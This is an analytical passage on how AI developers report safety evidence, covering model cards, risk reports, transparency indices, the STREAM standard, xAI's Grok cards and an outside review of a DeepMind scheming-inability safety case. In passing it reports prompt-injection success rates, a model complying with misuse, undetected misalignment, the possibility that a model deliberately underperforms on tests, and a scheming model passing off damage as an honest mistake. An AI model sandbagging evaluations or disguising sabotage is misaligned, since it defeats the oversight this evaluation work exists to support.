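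A four-month rule would have been stricter than Anthropic's schedule in 2026. Counting from late February, it would have required new tests by late June, shortly after the launch of Fable 5. Anthropic's report came about seven weeks after that deadline. But the suggestion concerned testing, so a developer could follow it without publishing anything. It also covered only the strongest model, so it would miss problems with refusals or honesty in smaller ones.

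There is less evidence that slower reports are better. Anthropic's experience in 2024 supports the idea, but the account comes from a company explaining why it missed its own deadline. Anthropic says it holds risk reports to a higher standard of thoroughness than system cards, and the August report's length and candour fit that aim. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of periodic reports, changed his mind after reading it because Anthropic had revealed so much more than it had to. However, METR's verdict on the February report shows that extra time does not guarantee a sound argument.

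### What readers lose at release

Just before a launch, a developer badly wants to go ahead but can still delay. If it has to publish its safety evidence on launch day, it must have at least some evidence by then. If it only has to report on a schedule, it could release a model in March, promise an analysis for August and discover in July that the tests were never run.

Similarly, according to one reply in the discussion of Google's conduct, critics objected to the Gemini card's month-long delay mainly because it suggested that Google had not done the thorough testing it had promised to do before release. A document published on launch day is useful partly because it proves that the testing came first. A report published several months later can prove this only if it dates each test.

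Under its schedule, Anthropic also decides whether a new model is significantly more capable and whether an internal model poses significantly greater risks, and therefore when the 30 days for publishing an analysis begin. Model 2 was in use by 15 July, so at least a month passed before the public learned that it existed. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomes the added transparency but cautions that the reports "still largely rely on self-reporting". GovAI hopes other companies will adopt risk reports too, but fears that some will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

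Anthropic can also change the thresholds between reports. It revised the novel biological weapons threshold on 26 May, two weeks before it launched Mythos 5, and the automated research threshold on 8 July, a week before the August report's coverage date. Under the July wording, a steady or slowing pace of AI progress does not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic argues that such a trend might continue unchanged, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration. It logs each revision with a short explanation, but readers comparing ratings in two reports have to check whether the definitions have changed. Mowshowitz expects developers to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

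The reports are narrower still because cyberattacks are not one of the three required threats, an omission Mowshowitz finds odd. Anthropic did cite cybersecurity incidents as its reason for raising its misalignment rating, but readers who want to know how well a model can hack, or how well its filters prevent this, still need the system card.

The same incidents show that a check at release can guarantee little. Anthropic's later investigation concluded that its audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. The company has since added pre-release tests of the behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Anthropic can run these tests on every new model within days, and customers will need the results at launch, when the next risk report may be months away.

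## What outside reviewers have measured

Several groups of researchers have scored safety documents from many developers against a common list of items. Their results show which subjects developers tend to leave out and how little detail they often give on the tests they report. None of the groups set out to compare formats, so the results show much less about addenda, shared cards and scheduled reports.

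### Transparency scores

Stanford has the longest-running outside review. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Among the companies scored in both years, Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29.

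The fall in scores may not be due to faster releases, because the Stanford team changed the index in the same year, adding indicators and making several existing ones harder to satisfy. Fewer companies also took part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74% a year earlier. In 2024, companies could use these reports to disclose information they had never published, which produced much of that year's gain. Anthropic wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. Some of the fall does reflect reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but withheld them in 2025.

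Much of the index has little to do with safety documents, since 34 of the 100 indicators concern data, computing power and other resources used to build the model. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish safety test results but seldom describe their methods in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the work. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Because the index covers flagship models, it would miss a small model released without a card or an update released without an addendum.

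Letting language models do the scoring is cheaper. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored 50 models this way for less than $3 in total. For each item on its list, a program searches the web for evidence. Three language models then label the information "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent" by majority vote. Of 100 possible points, 25 are for safety evaluations and 20 for critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks.

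The 50 models lost the most points on the items covering tests for deception (148), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116), each out of a possible 200 (4 points per model). The sample includes vision models, for which a missing deception test may not matter much. The weights are also debatable, since a developer earns two points for token counts and only one for red-teaming results.

The two projects rate xAI very differently. It is at the bottom of Stanford's index, but Mamirov and colleagues place it among the leaders at about 80%. Both results could be right, because xAI publishes short cards full of safety scores, which raise its score in the Atlas, but discloses little about how it builds its models, which counts heavily against it in Stanford's index. A customer can't judge from either number alone whether xAI's safety evidence is good.

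The Atlas also does not measure how much work readers must do to find information, one of the main drawbacks of the new formats. Its program gathers information from wherever it appears, so a developer that spreads a safety case over five documents can score as well as one that puts everything in a single card. This is a fair way to establish whether the information exists. The Atlas records the documents as they were at one time, though Mamirov and colleagues plan to track changes between versions.

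### Page counts and checklists

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2025 edition, it recorded how long each developer's main document was and how much detail the document gave on dangerous capabilities.

| Main model | Pages in the document | Pages on dangerous capabilities | Detail on biology and chemistry | Detail on hacking |
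|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 122, shared with Sonnet 4 | 36 | High | High |
| o3 | 31.5, shared with o4-mini | 16 | Moderate | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 8 | Moderate | High |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 14.5 | 1 | Minimal | Minimal |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22 | None | None | None |
| GLM-4 (Zhipu AI) | 12.5 | None | None | None |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | No card found | None | None | None |

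The table is useful for separating developers that report dangerous-capability results from those that do not. It also shows why page counts are a poor measure of quality. Google's three-page section on hacking was rated "high" for detail, while OpenAI's eight-page section was rated "moderate". When models share a card, it is unclear how many pages to credit to each. Reviewers also disagree on the length of the Claude 4 card, which Willison put at 120 pages, the Future of Life Institute at 122, and a reviewer in 2026 at 124.

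Checklists have a similar weakness when they record only whether a subject is present. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) checked ten cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, against 43 ethical requirements, scoring each requirement one or zero. All ten cards scored one for explaining the quality of their data and results. Because a sentence can score as much as a chapter on this scale, a short card or addendum can score well by mentioning every subject.

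### What a reader needs to judge a test

A more demanding approach is to ask whether a reader could interpret a particular result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for question-and-answer tests of dangerous knowledge in chemistry and biology. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, which the team developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

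| Group | What the developer should report | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The harm that the test relates to, the score that would cause concern, and a sample question | A score of 60% means little without knowing what the model had to do |
| Test and grading | The number and type of questions, and how the developer graded the answers | Multiple-choice questions are easier, and graders make mistakes |
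| Elicitation | The exact version tested, the safeguards in force, and how the testers tried to get the model's best performance | A model can look harmless because it refused or had poor instructions |
| Performance | Typical scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions | A small difference may be noise |
| Baseline | Scores of human experts or another suitable comparison | A low score may still beat most specialists |
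| Interpretation | The conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, any disagreements, and the time staff had to interpret the results | Readers can check whether the conclusion follows |

When developers must withhold details that would help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including its statement in the card. The standard covers only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a bad test.

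In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, scoring each test separately. OpenAI's o3 card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for a set of long biology questions. Anthropic's Claude 4 card reached 11 of 23 on its best-reported test, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro card reached 5 of 19. Anthropic's card was almost four times as long as OpenAI's, but its best-reported test was no better documented. It also included more tests, which this method doesn't credit.

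Missing details can change the meaning of a result. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. Some of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, but readers of Google's original chart could not have known that the model was near expert level.

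In the o3 card, OpenAI reported that both o3 and the older o1 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably become saturated and hidden the improvement. Carrying over such a result is risky because a developer could conclude that a new model was no more capable than the last.

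Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no sample questions, so readers could not tell whether it tested memory or planning.

Between them, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues compared, and fully met eight. This suggests that developers could improve quickly by copying one another. None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of what evidence would have overturned its conclusion. The reports were among the most detailed of the time, and all were written before the standard existed. The three reviewers had helped to write the standard. They sent their judgements to the companies for comment, but conceded that others might score some items differently.

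### xAI's two cards

The same criteria help in reading xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Both are short, about seven or eight pages, and contain real results on refusals, deception, biology and hacking. A customer moving from Grok 4 to Grok 4.20 would want to compare the two cards.

| Test | Grok 4, in the 2025 card | Grok 4, in the 2026 card | Grok 4.20, in the 2026 card |
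|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.60 in the API, 0.71 in the consumer product | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Dishonesty under pressure | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Harmful tasks carried out with tools | 0.14 | Not given | 0.30 |
| Successful prompt-injection attacks | 0.02 | Not given | 0.33 |

In the 2026 card, xAI lists Grok 4's scores beside the new model's for deception, sycophancy and dangerous capabilities, but omits Grok 4's scores for the last two tests, where the new model's scores look far worse. xAI also writes that its safety training greatly improves the system's robustness to attack, but the table shows that a third of prompt injections succeeded.

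The test setup may explain some or all of the decline. xAI ran Grok 4 with standing instructions that warned it about attacks, and does not state whether Grok 4.20 had the same instructions. STREAM's criterion on safeguards is meant to prevent this confusion, although the standard formally covers only chemistry and biology. Without that information, a customer whose software reads untrusted emails or web pages cannot tell whether Grok 4.20 is more dangerous to use than Grok 4.

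xAI writes that Grok 4.20 does worse than human experts on a set of genetic cloning problems, but the table in its model card gives the model 0.67 and the humans 0.60. A checklist that only records whether each item is present would miss this inconsistency, because the card includes a score, a human baseline and an interpretation.

xAI does report one unwelcome change clearly. When the standing instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 went along with it in 32% of cases, compared with 16% for Grok 4. The company also gave outside testers an early version of Grok 4.20, but the card does not name them or separate their findings from xAI's own.

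### Tracing a safety case to its evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google's 2025 paper on stealth and situational awareness includes one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) tried to trace its argument from the main claim down to the tests.

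Google argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming. It reasons that a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a highly skilled human to do so, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor results on the two sets of challenges show it lacks at least one of these.

Before they reached the tests, the reviewers could not establish whether Google had used the argument to decide on the release or had written it only as research. Google did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths. The argument applied to "internal deployment", but it was unclear whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether "the model" included the tools, memory and filters that would be used with it.

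Barrett and colleagues also disputed the first step, Google's assumption that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google had supported it with a short comparison to human employees. Barrett and colleagues cited two accidents in response. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both accidents required only access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks, not stealth.

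The CrowdStrike case is stronger than the Knight Capital case, because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Google could reply that both were honest mistakes, while its argument is about a scheming model. The reviewers' objection still weakens the claim that such a model would need exceptional stealth, because it could cause the same damage with a change that looked like a mistake.

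On the second step, the reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked these abilities on Google's chosen tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in real use. Google had not ruled out, for instance, that the model was deliberately doing badly on the tests.

Barrett and colleagues also object to Google's reliance on alert thresholds to carry results over from one regular test to the next. They point out that developers are working to improve some of the relevant abilities, because a model that understands its situation is more useful. They wanted Google to specify what behaviour would invalidate the safety case.

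The reviewers were deliberately severe. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, and they held Google's paper to the standard for a release decision, which it may not have been meant to meet. They also praised Google for publishing an unusually explicit argument, without which they could not have found the gaps.

The review took six people about a day a week for three months, or four person-months. Google has recently published or revised a Gemini card every 11 or 12 days, which comes to about eight in three months. Outsiders can review only a few documents this closely, and they will often finish after a newer model is on sale. Their work would be more useful if Google kept a stable safety case and updated it for each model, instead of making a new argument every few weeks.

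### Days from release to first safety document

The table gives the delay for twelve releases by five developers. The delay runs from the day the public or paying customers could first use the model to the day the first document, however short, with safety results for it came out.

| Release | Developer | Public release | First safety document | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | OpenAI | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
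| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 April 2025 | 14 May 2025, scores on a web page | 30 |
| o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | By 20 August 2025 | Up to 42 |
| GPT-5 chat model update | OpenAI | 3 October 2025 | 27 October 2025 | 24 |
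| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 12 November 2025 | 12 November 2025 | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | Before the card | 7 April 2026 | Late by an unknown number |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 8 April 2026 | By 3 June 2026 | 0 to 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 24 July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 13 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 0 |

Some of the dates are uncertain. The Grok 4 card gives only the date of its last update, so an earlier version may have existed. xAI wrote the Grok 4.20 card after the model was already in xAI's consumer apps, and the card gives no launch date. Muse Spark's release date comes from Axios. Samadi (2026) discusses Meta's safety report for the model in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, so the report came out no later than that article. Argon's delay would be 13 days if counted from its restricted release to security specialists.

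The table includes the best-known delays, the xAI and Meta models, and several punctual releases for comparison. Because these releases are not a random sample, the table cannot be used to calculate an average delay or rank developers. It also leaves out models that never had a card, such as Gemini 2.0 Pro, so a developer that publishes nothing looks better by this measure than one that publishes late.

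The delay figures also don't account for what the first document contained. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had no dangerous-capability results. Measuring to the version that included them would roughly double the delay, to as much as 45 days.

The four late documents with exact dates appeared 22 to 30 days after release. That delay was modest when a model stayed current for many months, but at Google's recent release rate, a customer could have moved to another model before the first model's card was published.

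### Format, pace and other causes

None of these studies separates the effect of format or pace from other reasons for thin reporting. Wan and colleagues compare companies by openness of their models, type of customer, country, and whether they signed the EU's code of practice, but not by how often they release models or what kind of document they publish. They attribute the large differences mainly to how much each company prioritizes transparency. With 13 companies that differ in so many ways, a separate effect of pace would be hard to find even if it existed.

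Meta's reports are limited evidence that fast releases alone don't explain thin safety documentation. For Llama 4 in 2025, Meta described its dangerous-capability tests in about a page, without numbers. A year later, when the industry was releasing models faster, it published a far more detailed report on Muse Spark, with confidence intervals and a change log. According to Samadi, Meta reported that the model had probably reached a high-risk level in chemistry and biology before Meta added safeguards, and argued that the safeguards reduced the remaining risk enough for use in its Meta AI product. Meta had organised the report around a safety framework, and California's law had taken effect in the meantime, so either could explain the improvement.

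Samadi comes closest to judging formats. He read eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and asked whether an outsider could follow the reasoning from tests to thresholds, safeguards and the release decision. For Gemini 3 Pro, that meant reading a model card, a safety report and a supplement on methods. He thought three documents were not necessarily worse than one long report if readers had a clear route through them, but he saw a danger that the short card would circulate without the evidence behind it. His reading is sensible, but it is one person's judgment, and he used no scoring system that others could repeat.

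*Silent Revision* (2026) measures undisclosed changes in developers' safety frameworks, but not in their cards. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a collection that held 101,955 test results for 5,816 models in June. The collection could restore some of the side-by-side comparison that OpenAI's hub once offered, but its scores do not show whether a developer's format made the evidence easier or harder to find.

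A better study would compare documents from the same developer. Researchers could use STREAM to score the GPT-5 card, the GPT-5.1 addendum and the longer GPT-5.2 update, which differ in format but cover the same model family. To separate the effect of format from that of pace, they would need more releases, including full cards written quickly and addenda written without time pressure. They would also need to know how long staff had to interpret the results before each release, which developers should already report under STREAM.
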